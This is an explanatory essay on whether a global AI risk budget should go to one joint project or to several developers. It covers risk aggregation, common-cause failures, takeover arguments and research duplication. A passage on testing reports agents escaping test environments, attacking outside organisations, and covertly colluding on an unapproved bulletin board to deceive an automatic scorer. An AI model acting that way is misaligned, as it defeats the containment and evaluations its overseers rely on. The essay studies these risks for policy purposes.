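# Whether a global AI risk budget should go to one joint project or many developers

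## What a global AI risk budget is, and the two ways to spend it

A risk budget for artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed ceiling on the total probability, across all developers, of an AI catastrophe over a stated period. The example throughout is a ceiling of 1% over ten years. Developers spend the budget by doing things that use up part of the permitted probability, such as training a stronger model or releasing one to the public. Governments that agreed on such a ceiling would still have to decide who may spend it. They could give the whole 1% to a joint project, meaning one jointly governed organisation that alone may develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). Or they could divide it among several independent developers, each with its own share.

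No such budget exists for AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on the speed of AI development. The accord doesn't limit total risk either. The best working precedent comes from space exploration, where agencies have shared out a permitted chance of contaminating Mars.

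The closest proposal for AI is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under one of its four options, outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk each company runs, and the US government would hold every company below a limit, for example 1% existential risk per month. To illustrate how it got that figure, the group assumed that going at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outdoes top experts at virtually every mental task would take a year and a half and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. It also assumed that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that works out to roughly 1% a month each. The group says it is highly uncertain about the inputs.

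A monthly limit per company is not yet a budget, because the total risk it permits grows with every month and every company that joins. It is also far looser than the example used here, since three companies each taking a 1% risk per month would use up a ten-year allowance of 1% in about ten days.

The phrase "risk budget" is also used more narrowly, for a single AI system. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for monitoring AI risk continuously, divides a risk budget among the system's datasets, hardware and models. In that scheme, as in a global budget, the total can stay within its limit even when one part exceeds its own, because another part has used less than its allowance.

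### What the 1% has to refer to

Engineers in other dangerous industries have worked with numerical risk limits for decades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Researchers who want to apply such limits to AI propose first deciding how much risk is tolerable. Analysts would then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit, and specify the safeguards that would bring it back under.

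A risk budget of 1% over ten years is generous by the aviation standard. Spread evenly, it is about one chance in nine million per hour, more than a hundred times the limit for one aircraft, and the event would be far worse. Whether the budget is generous by the standards of AI depends largely on what counts as a catastrophe.

Definitions of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of ten thousand in deaths alone. The Future of Life Institute's *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) sets the threshold at a hundred deaths or $1 billion of property damage, in one event or over any twelve months. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi survey in which 272 experts revised their estimates over several rounds, sets it at around a million deaths or $100 billion in financial loss. Even with that higher threshold, the panel put 18 of 24 AI risks above a 10% chance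 of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. If the panel is right, a 1% risk budget using that definition is already exceeded, though a purely financial shock could meet the $100 billion test. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, counts only an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

In the running example, catastrophe means more than a million deaths or an irreversible loss of human control. This definition leaves open whether a seizure of power by the people who run an AI project counts. The choice affects the comparison because the risk of such a seizure differs between a joint project and a group of rivals.

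A risk budget has to define its period as carefully as the harm it covers. Gan uses a hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet. These monthly rates add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives *H* = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. A 1% probability over ten years allows a cumulative hazard of about 0.01005, or 0.000084 a month if developers spread it evenly. They could also save most of the ten-year budget for later models that may be more useful or better understood. A monthly ceiling would prevent this, because it resets each month and any unused risk lapses.

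Two activities use up the risk budget. Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes "state hazard", the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, which builds up with every month of use, from "step hazard", the danger of advancing to a stronger model, which depends on how far the frontier moves. Pausing development stops step hazard but not state hazard. A developer that used its whole share on training would therefore have none left to keep its models in service, so a prudent developer would hold some back. The budget also has to count risk when a developer takes it on, because a model released in year nine might cause a catastrophe in year twelve. If risk were counted only when harm occurred, every developer would have a reason to push danger past the budget's end date.

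A global AI risk budget has to count absolute risk, measured from a baseline without the AI systems it covers. Many AI developers instead judge their models by marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found no agreement on that baseline. Some developers compare a model with human performance, others with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which absolute risk climbs across the industry while each comparison looks harmless. For example, if two companies release equally dangerous models and each measures its model against the other's, both can report almost no marginal risk. The reported risks then add up to almost nothing, even though the world has gone from no dangerous models to two.

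A related choice is whether developers may earn allowance back if AI lowers other dangers, for instance by helping to defend against cyberattacks. Conventional risk management allows such trades under the principle of "globally at least equivalent", which lets an organisation accept a risk if it has removed as much or more elsewhere. The running example does not allow this, because it caps gross risk from AI and counts any reduction in other risks as a benefit.

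### How far developers are from stating a number

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risk. These are the natural place to look for a company's own risk limit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve for the research organisation SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

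Companies scored worse on setting a risk tolerance. Meta came first with 22%, ahead of OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, though several gave one of the two. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI gave a figure for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but did not set a tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind described its thresholds for misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) as exploratory and attached no acceptance criteria to them.

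The scores cover only companies' written commitments as of December 2025, and actual practice may be better or worse. SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42. But checking whether a framework states a number takes little judgement, and leaving the number out has legal consequences. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a regulator cannot hold a company to a probability it never wrote down.

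The frameworks instead set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer promises to apply certain safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that ability is only a stand-in for risk, because it shows that a harm is possible but leaves out much of what makes it likely, such as who the attackers are and what defences they face. They also found that frameworks treat risks one at a time and often have no explicit rule for judging the total, and they list tracking the build-up of risk across the whole industry as an open problem. In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than individual companies. A global AI budget would need a body with the same role, and that body would start with almost no numbers from the companies to build on.

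### One project, or the developers that exist now

Under the joint project, member governments would own or supervise the only organisation allowed to work at the frontier, and its governing body would decide how to use the 1%. One template is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, proposes as a way to put advanced AI under democratic oversight, along with a worldwide cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a system. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work.)

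The many-developer structure would start from today's industry. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead it at the end of 2026, and the AI Futures Project also assumes three in its example. Equal shares of the running budget would give each about a third of a percentage point. If all twelve companies with safety frameworks qualified, each would get less than a tenth of a point, so a developer's share would depend heavily on how "frontier" is defined.

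A global budget would have to cover Chinese developers too, and they are not far behind. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. Gan therefore treats a year as the longest delay that a regulator in the leading country can allow. That limit applies when the rival is free to continue. If one budget bound both countries, the leader could delay longer without losing its lead.

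An AI risk budget might well have to be global. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that with the right choices "we can make [the risks of AI] very small". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project that very small risk would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require international coordination. A ceiling of 1% is one way to quantify "very small", and if Lifland is right, a country acting alone probably couldn't meet it.

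### What it means to spend it best

With total risk fixed at 1%, the better structure is the one that produces more benefit. Three kinds of benefit matter here. The most obvious is useful capability, which includes medical research, scientific results and ordinary paid work. Another is safety knowledge, meaning methods for making models do what their developers intend, seeing what happens inside them and testing them. The last is wide access, since a powerful system that a few officials keep to themselves does less good than one that many people can use.

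Safety knowledge differs from the other items on this list because it also makes the rest of the budget go further. Gan models it as a stock that lowers the hazard of every later model. In the paper's main scenario, the final model would have about 57 times the permitted hazard without protection, so safety research has to halve the hazard nearly six times. A laboratory that put all its computing power into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving. Gan then examines a policy in which the laboratory does only safety research at first, and later follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Its computing stock has grown in the meantime, so development uses a smaller share of it. Under cautious assumptions about how productive the research is, one version of this policy cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose all the value of AI services in the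 first two years, which amounts to 13% of the value over five years.

These figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Still, they show how much the order of spending can matter and how strict the running example is, since even 8% is eight times the allowance. Gan reports risk and the value of services separately and does not convert one into the other. A comparison of the two structures should likewise keep the benefits separate, because there is no accepted rate for trading a faster cure against broader access. If one structure does better on all three benefits, the comparison is easy. Otherwise, it depends on what people value.

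### The case for each

Most of the arguments on both sides come from a debate about centralising AI development in general, in which nobody holds total risk constant. Those arguments change if regulators measure risk and enforce a binding budget. For example, developers competing recklessly could no longer push total risk above 1%, but they could still use up the budget on work that brings little benefit.

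Advocates of a joint project, such as Miotti, begin from the failure of voluntary restraint. Miotti calls such restraint an inappropriate and insufficient response to the risk of extinction. Gan's economic model of competing laboratories gives these advocates some support. In the model, each laboratory gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds, and each races harder as the number of laboratories grows. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier developers, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, though it asks for international tools to set the pace and does not call for a single project. A single organisation would have no rival to outrun at the frontier, could pool computing power and staff, and would have fewer separate security systems to defend against thieves.

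Amodei makes the best-known case for several developers, and has an obvious stake in it as head of one of them. He argues that a careful company can set off a "Race to the Top" by publishing safety techniques that others adopt and by attracting recruits who tell the companies they turned down why. He grants that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. The research organisation Forethought gives other reasons in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which covers only Western projects: rivals have the expertise and motive to expose one another's malpractice, they compete to sell better services to more people at lower prices, and merging them might reduce innovation. Forethought leans against centralising, with great uncertainty, chiefly because it would concentrate power. A single project could copy some of these advantages by policy, for instance by letting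 many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access. Forethought replies that a project can reverse a policy far more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

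## How risk adds up across separate projects

Governments that divide a risk budget need to know how the parts combine. The simplest case has *N* projects whose failures are independent, meaning that a catastrophe at one project makes a catastrophe at another neither more nor less likely. If *p*1 is the probability that the first project causes a catastrophe during the budget period, the probability that it does not is 1 − *p*1. The world avoids catastrophe only if every project does, and the probabilities of independent events multiply, so:

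total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*1)(1 − *p*2)…(1 − *pN*)

Two projects with a 10% risk each have a total risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Adding the two risks gives 20%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the 1% chance that both fail. The correction is tiny in the running example, where four equal projects sharing a 1% risk budget get 0.2509% each instead of 0.25%.

Real developers would differ in how safe they are. Suppose four careful developers each carry a 0.1% risk and a fifth, careless one carries 1%. The total is about 1.4%, and the careless developer accounts for more than 70% of it. Closing a careful developer would cut the total to 1.3%, while closing the careless one would cut it to 0.4%. A regulator should therefore worry about the most dangerous developer before the number of developers. Merging would also help. A group's total risk is never lower than that of its most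 dangerous member, so even a joint project as dangerous as the careless developer would lower the total from 1.4% to 1%, as long as it did no more risky work than that developer had done.

The formula applies to kinds of risk as well as to projects. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that AI poses several credible, independent catastrophic risks, which raises the chance that at least one of them happens. Solving technical alignment would remove the risk from misaligned systems but leave others, such as deliberate misuse. Even a joint project with no rivals would use up the whole budget if it faced a 0.5% risk from misalignment and a 0.5% risk from misuse.

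A regulator can keep the total under the ceiling without knowing whether failures are independent, because the total cannot exceed the sum of the projects' individual risks (Boole's inequality). Four shares of 0.25% therefore keep the total to at most 1%. But this guarantee covers only catastrophes that one project causes by itself. If two developers' models were harmless alone but caused a disaster by interacting, neither developer's estimate would include it, and the regulator would have to reserve part of the budget for such cases. Nuclear engineers have a similar problem. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, notes that analysts have often estimated the risk of a site with several reactors by summing the reactors' individual risks, which can miss complex interactions during an accident.

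### Failures that several projects share

Separate projects can also fail together because of a shared flaw, method or supplier, which is called a common-cause failure. Reliability engineers often represent this with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that a fraction β of a component's failure rate λ comes from causes common to the whole group, so the common-cause rate is βλ and the independent rate is (1 − β)λ. The model assumes that a common cause always disables every component.

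The same split works for AI projects. If each of *N* projects has a risk *p*, then β*p* is common to all of them and (1 − β)*p* is its own. The common part counts once, however many projects share it, while the independent parts add up. For small risks:

total risk ≈ *p*[β + *N*(1 − β)]

With four projects and a 1% budget, the allowance per project is 0.25% when β = 0, 0.4% when β = 0.5 and the full 1% when β = 1. When β = 0.5, the four allowances add up to 1.6%, but the total risk is 1% because each allowance includes the same 0.2% of common risk.

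Reactor analysts use the same structure. For a site with two reactors, the Finnish research centre VTT describes the frequency of core damage at one unit as the sum of an independent part and the frequency of simultaneous damage at both. According to NEI Magazine, a study of a two-reactor reference site by the US nuclear regulator found that damage to more than one unit was always less frequent than damage to one, by a margin that depended on how strongly the units were linked.

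Engineers usually worry about common causes because they can disable a device and its backup together. A plant may have two safety devices so that one can do the job if the other breaks. Suppose each has a 1% chance of failing unnoticed between tests. By Rausand and Lundteigen's formula, a β of 10% makes it about 16 times as likely that both are out of action when needed. With AI projects, a single failure is enough for catastrophe, so the same β would lower the total for two projects from 2*p* to 1.9*p*. Shared flaws lower the total only because the sum holds each project's own risk fixed. A flaw that made every project more dangerous would raise *p* as well as β. And if people were counting on one developer's safe AI to contain another's unsafe one, a flaw common to both would remove that protection.

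Nobody has measured β for AI projects. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives values from 0.5% to 10% depending on the equipment, and the worst possible rating on an older checklist gives 30%. Even at 30%, four developers could each have a risk of only 0.32%. AI projects may well be more closely linked than a β of 30% implies. Rausand and Lundteigen list shared designs, software, staff and procedures among the features that make components fail together, and leading AI developers hire from the same pool and train their models in similar ways.

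The danger for a regulator is overestimating β. If it gave four developers 0.4% each, expecting β to be 0.5, and their failures were in fact independent, the total would be 1.6%. If it assumed independence and β was really 0.5, the total would be about 0.63%, leaving more than a third of the budget unused. A regulator whose first duty is to keep total risk under the ceiling would accept the unused budget.

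Developers who share a method do not necessarily fail together. Suppose a standard alignment method has a 10% chance of not working, and if it doesn't work, each of the four developers using it independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each developer then has a 1% risk overall. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 3.4%, much closer to the 3.9% for independent projects than to the 1% that the beta-factor model gives when β = 1.

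### Where the cost of splitting appears

These calculations all take each project's risk as given, whereas a binding budget fixes the total risk and requires each project to stay within its share. Splitting the budget then no longer raises the probability of catastrophe, which is at most 1% under either structure. It does reduce the benefit, because each of four independent developers must stop at 0.25% risk, while a joint project could continue to 1%.

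How much benefit developers lose by splitting the risk budget depends on how much each can achieve with a smaller share. Suppose a project's benefit grows with the square root of the risk it takes, because it does its safest and most useful work first. If a joint project using the full 1% produces one unit of benefit, each of four developers using 0.25% produces half a unit. If the developers all achieve different things, together they produce two units, twice as much as the joint project. If they all make the same discoveries, they produce only half a unit in total for the same total risk.

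Some work also can't be divided among developers. If training a certain model carries a 0.4% risk, no developer with a 0.25% share of the budget may train it, but a joint project with the full 1% could do so and have 0.6% left. Four developers would then leave the budget unused, and none of them could take the most valuable step. Letting them trade shares would solve this, but it would temporarily make one developer more like a joint project.

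If developers can exceed the budget, the harm from splitting it is extra risk. When one of four developers takes 1% and the others keep to 0.25%, the total is 1.7%. When all four take 1%, it is 3.9%. A joint project could also use four times its allowance, which would create about the same risk as all four developers taking 1%. The case against several developers is then that rivalry gives them more reason to exceed their limits. Under a binding budget, much of the harm that critics of several developers count as added danger would instead be slower progress.

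### A toy example of pooled safety effort

So far, we have assumed that each project's risk doesn't depend on how many projects there are. In practice, a developer's safety depends partly on how much safety work it can draw on. A toy example shows how much this could matter, using illustrative numbers that are not estimates of real risk.

Suppose a project with no safety work has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, and *s* units of safety effort reduce this to 10% × e^(−*s*). Each unit then removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The world has four units, and can put them all into one project or divide them equally among four developers, whose failures are independent. Developers who share their findings benefit from one another's effort as well as their own.

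| Arrangement | Units of effort behind each project | Risk per project | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint project | 4 | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Four developers, no sharing | 1 | 3.7% | 13.9% |
| Four developers, sharing half their findings | 2.5 | 0.82% | 3.2% |
| Four developers, sharing 90% | 3.7 | 0.25% | 0.99% |
| Four developers, sharing everything | 4 | 0.18% | 0.73% |

Four developers that keep their findings to themselves are together about 76 times as dangerous as the joint project. They are also more dangerous than a single project that does no safety work, which carries a 10% risk. If they share all their findings, they are still four times as dangerous as the joint project, because each of the four can fail. To meet the 1% budget, they have to share roughly 90% of their findings.

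With a binding budget, separate developers need more effort to stay within the limit. The joint project needs 2.3 units of effort to get its risk down to 1%. Four developers that share everything need 3.7 units between them, and four that share nothing need 14.7, because each has to do all the work itself. If only four units are available, the developers that share nothing could meet the limit only by building less dangerous, and probably less useful, models.

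The example favours the joint project in several ways. It assumes that a large organisation uses its effort as well as four small ones. If the joint project wasted half its effort, its risk would be 1.35%, which is over the budget and higher than the risk from four developers with full sharing. The joint project matches those four developers when it wastes about 35% of its effort. The example also assumes that returns to safety work never tail off. If risk fell more slowly, as 10% divided by (1 + *s*)², the joint project would have a risk of 0.4%, four sharing developers 1.6% and four separate developers 9.6%. The options would rank in the same order, with smaller gaps between them.

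The example simplifies sharing in ways that could make it look better or worse than it is. Some safety work, such as testing a particular model or guarding a particular building, helps only the developer that does it, so sharing everything may be impossible. But developers that rely on the same findings are also more likely to fail for the same reason, which can lower the total risk. With β at 0.5, the total under full sharing would be 0.46% instead of 0.73%. This again assumes that sharing does not spread a flawed method to developers that would otherwise have avoided it. The example also fixes the total effort at four units, but competition could increase it if customers demanded safer products, or reduce it if developers moved staff to building more capable models.

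### More draws from the urn

One reply to Forethought's case against centralising used the sum formula to argue for a single project. Its author compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws, which raises the chance that somebody draws a misaligned system. Racing raises the risk further, because hurried developers build less safely and draw more often, but more projects would mean more draws even if nobody raced.

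The argument also assumes that a misaligned system does more harm than an aligned one can prevent. The author believes this because attack is easier than defence. If one group tried to destroy humanity and an equally equipped group tried to protect it, the destroyers would win, because people are easy to kill and threatening a few of them might be enough to gain control. Having an aligned system three months earlier would not help much. The author would prefer a controlled process that inspects each new system, uses any aligned one for alignment research, and builds another only when it is very unlikely to be misaligned.

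Defenders of the note replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that one success might be enough. A responsible developer could share a solution, or produce experimental evidence of danger so convincing that every other project became more careful. Suppose each project has an independent 40% chance of solving alignment. With one project, the chance of a good outcome is 40%. With five, it is 1% if a single failure would be catastrophic, since all five must succeed, and 92% if a single success would protect everyone.

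One defender expected successful projects to rescue the others for the next few years, but thought this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. The urn argument's author doubted that companies would give a valuable solution to competitors. The definition of catastrophe also matters. Under the running example, a million deaths use up the budget even if another developer's AI then stops the disaster from spreading, which favours the urn argument.

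The urn image comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom 2019), where the balls are inventions. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing forbidden acts, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question.

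In Bostrom's urn, each ball is a technology that the world draws once, so four developers that build the same kind of AI draw a single ball, which is black or white for all of them. In the reply to Forethought, each developer's system is a separate ball, and one can be misaligned while the others are safe. This difference affects how the risks add up. Bostrom's version resembles β = 1, and the reply's version resembles β = 0.

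A related idea, the unilateralist's curse, explains why one agent may take an action that most would not. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider *N* agents who all want the common good and can each take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each agent has probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For example, if the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time, while the chance that at least one of four agents does is about 50%. This happens even though no agent is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic estimate determines whether anyone acts, much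 as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the curse to AI development, where even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe and the least cautious may determine the outcome. The curse concerns the decision to build, so it would hold even if every system were certain to turn out the same way. This differs from the urn argument, which is about how systems turn out after developers build them and doesn't depend on developers disagreeing about the danger.

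Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse, including a majority vote, deference to an existing institution and a higher bar for acting alone. In one version of their model, each of two agents should act only if it estimates the action's value at above 0.54, and each of four only if it estimates the value at above 1. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped experiments with recombinant DNA until scientists could discuss the dangers together at the Asilomar conference the following year. A binding risk budget could play a similar role for AI, provided someone other than the developers estimates the risk. If developers made their own estimates, the most optimistic would be able to do the most work with the same share of the budget.

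A joint project could suffer from the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this happens when any one member can block an action, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can. If five governments each independently had a 16% chance of misjudging a good plan as bad, and each had a veto, they would block it 58% of the time. With a majority vote, they would block it about 3% of the time. A joint project with vetoes might therefore leave much of its risk budget unused, which would keep people safe but forgo the benefits the budget was meant to allow.

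The main objection to the urn argument is that draws are neither independent nor equally risky. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers can argue that their systems are safe, gives 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* as the total risk from *n* parts of an AI system, each with risk *p*. It calls this formula naive, partly because developers react to failed attempts. If they catch one system competently trying to escape from their servers, they will probably watch similar systems more closely. Companies could react to each other's incidents in the same way. Suppose four projects run in sequence, each with a 0.25% chance of catastrophe and a 50% chance of a near miss that leads everyone to stop. The total risk is then 0.47% instead of 1%. This reduction depends on rivals learning of the near miss and responding to it, which they couldn't do if the developer hid it.

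Risk also varies from one model to the next. A company that copies a model others have already tested may be taking less risk than the company that first built it, though it could also have worse safeguards. Later models may be safer because alignment research has improved, or more dangerous because they are more capable. A single project also takes a risk with each model it trains. If it trained ten frontier models in succession, it would take that risk more times than four developers that trained two each.

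## Duplicated work and diversity of research

Four rival developers will often each do work that a joint project would do only once. Some of this repetition only costs money, which a risk budget doesn't limit. The rest uses up permitted risk, and whether the repetition is worth that risk depends largely on how much the developers' attempts differ.

### What rival developers repeat

Large training runs are the most expensive work that developers duplicate. Each frontier company collects its own data and trains its own general-purpose model, usually without telling the others how. The chips and electricity cost money, but the risk comes from the finished model, which may be dangerous in ways its developer hasn't noticed. A company catching up with a rival adds little step hazard, because it doesn't move the frontier, but its model could still be misaligned even if the rival's is not.

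Developers also repeat one another's tests for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the tests that eight developers run, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Anthropic, for example, checks whether its models could help people with little expertise carry out basic steps towards a biological weapon, partly with virology tasks it developed with SecureBio. Writing similar tests several times only costs money, and it can be worth the money if the tests differ. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that when the two companies ran their tests on each other's models, Anthropic said no single team could think of every worthwhile test.

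Testing models can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. By early August, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported models hacking into real organisations during routine pre-release tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A global budget would have to count the risk from such tests against developers' allowances. If four companies each run a hazardous test, they take the risk four times, although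 each also learns something about its own model.

The same incidents show why a model's use inside a company counts as well as its public release. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that both companies' agents escaped internal environments that the companies had believed secure. This kind of risk depends more on how much work a model does, and how freely it can act, than on the number of companies. A joint project that ran as many agents as four rivals combined would avoid little of this risk.

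Storing model weights in one merged project could make them easier or harder to steal. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Forethought separates exposure that grows with the number of projects, such as the number of security systems that could fail, from exposure that grows with total size, such as the number of staff and buildings. Merging four companies reduces only the first kind. If the merged project grew larger than the four had been together, it could be easier to steal from than they were, and as a more valuable target it might attract earlier and more serious attacks.

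| Activity | What repeating it costs in money | What repeating it costs in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Chips, electricity, data | Another model that may be dangerous in its own way |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Writing similar tests | Another chance for agents to escape during a test |
| Using models internally | Building similar tools | Little, if total use stays the same |
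| Storing model weights | Similar security equipment | Another store for thieves to break into |

Much of the work that competitors duplicate adds almost no risk. If three companies separately discover the same way to clean training data, they waste two research teams' time but use none of the risk budget. A regulator trying to reduce the risk from duplicated work should therefore concentrate on full-size training runs, hazardous tests and stored weights.

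### When another attempt is worth having

Economists have given reasons to expect both too many competing research efforts and too few. Glenn Loury, in *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), modelled identical firms that each pay for a research programme and then wait a random time for a discovery. The first to succeed takes the whole prize. Each firm considers its own chance of winning but ignores how its entry lowers everyone else's, so too many firms join when entry is free. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity* (1980), modelled an industry that can spend too much on research in total while each firm achieves too little, because the firms are paying for the same improvements.

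For example, suppose a discovery is worth 100, each attempt costs 10 and has an independent 30% chance of success, and firms that succeed have an equal chance of taking the prize. The fourth attempt raises the chance that anyone succeeds by about 10 percentage points, which just covers its cost. The fifth adds only 7 points, so society should stop at four. But a ninth firm can still expect to earn 10.7, more than its cost of 10, mostly by winning prizes that another firm would have won. Nine firms therefore enter, and the net value of the research is 6 instead of the 36 it would be with four.

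These firms pay for their own research, but AI developers bear only part of the danger they create, so without a budget the excess would probably be worse among them. With a binding budget, the regulator controls entry by deciding how many developers get a share. It therefore has to judge when one more attempt is no longer worth the risk.

Richard Nelson made the classic argument for several attempts in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961). When nobody knows which design will work, it can be cheaper to pursue several for a while than to commit to the wrong one. The early stages of development usually cost much less than the later ones and reveal a lot about each design, so managers can start several and drop the weaker ones before the expensive stages begin.

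The benefit depends on the attempts being different. If *n* different approaches each have an independent 30% chance of working, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.7^*n*. That is 51% for two approaches, 76% for four and 97% for ten. If ten teams all use the same approach, and it works either for everyone or for no one, the chance stays at 30%. Nelson's and Loury's arguments are compatible. In the example with a prize of 100, Nelson's justifies the first four attempts and Loury's explains why five more follow.

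### The second American weapons laboratory

The United States once deliberately duplicated a dangerous research programme. Until 1952 a single laboratory, Los Alamos in New Mexico, designed all its nuclear weapons. Edward Teller, a physicist who had left Los Alamos unhappy with its progress on the hydrogen bomb, campaigned for a second laboratory. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, supported him. They argued that competition would speed up the work and that Los Alamos had become too cautious. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, objected that a new laboratory would divide scarce talent and damage morale at Los Alamos. The commission gave way after the Air Force showed interest in sponsoring a laboratory itself, and Livermore opened in California in September 1952.

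Two months later Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device, which removed the most urgent reason for having a rival. Livermore's first two nuclear tests, in the spring of 1953, fell far short of their expected power, and the first was too weak to destroy its whole test tower. Its first thermonuclear test, in 1954, was also disappointing. The laboratory established its reputation later in the decade with a small, light warhead for the Navy's Polaris submarine missile, after Teller had promised more than Los Alamos was willing to.

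Sybil Francis's doctoral thesis on the rivalry, *Warhead Politics* (1995), connects Livermore's boldness to its position as the newcomer. Livermore had to offer the armed forces something Los Alamos did not, so it took on more adventurous designs. This boldness also caused problems. In the 1960s engineers found that a faulty safety mechanism would have prevented many of Livermore's Polaris warheads from exploding.

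Livermore fits Nelson's argument fairly well, because it contributed most when it stopped pursuing the goal Los Alamos was about to reach and tried something different. It is weaker evidence for dividing a budget among companies. One government agency paid for both laboratories and the University of California managed both, which makes them more like two teams in a joint project than like OpenAI and Google. It is also impossible to know what Los Alamos would have achieved with Livermore's staff and money.

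### How different separately built systems turn out

Livermore had strong reasons to differ from Los Alamos. Without such reasons, teams that work separately may still produce similar products with the same flaws. Software engineers learned this from a method called N-version programming, in which several teams each write their own version of the same program and a computer takes a majority vote of the results. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

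*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 trial cases. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million random cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two of those cases.

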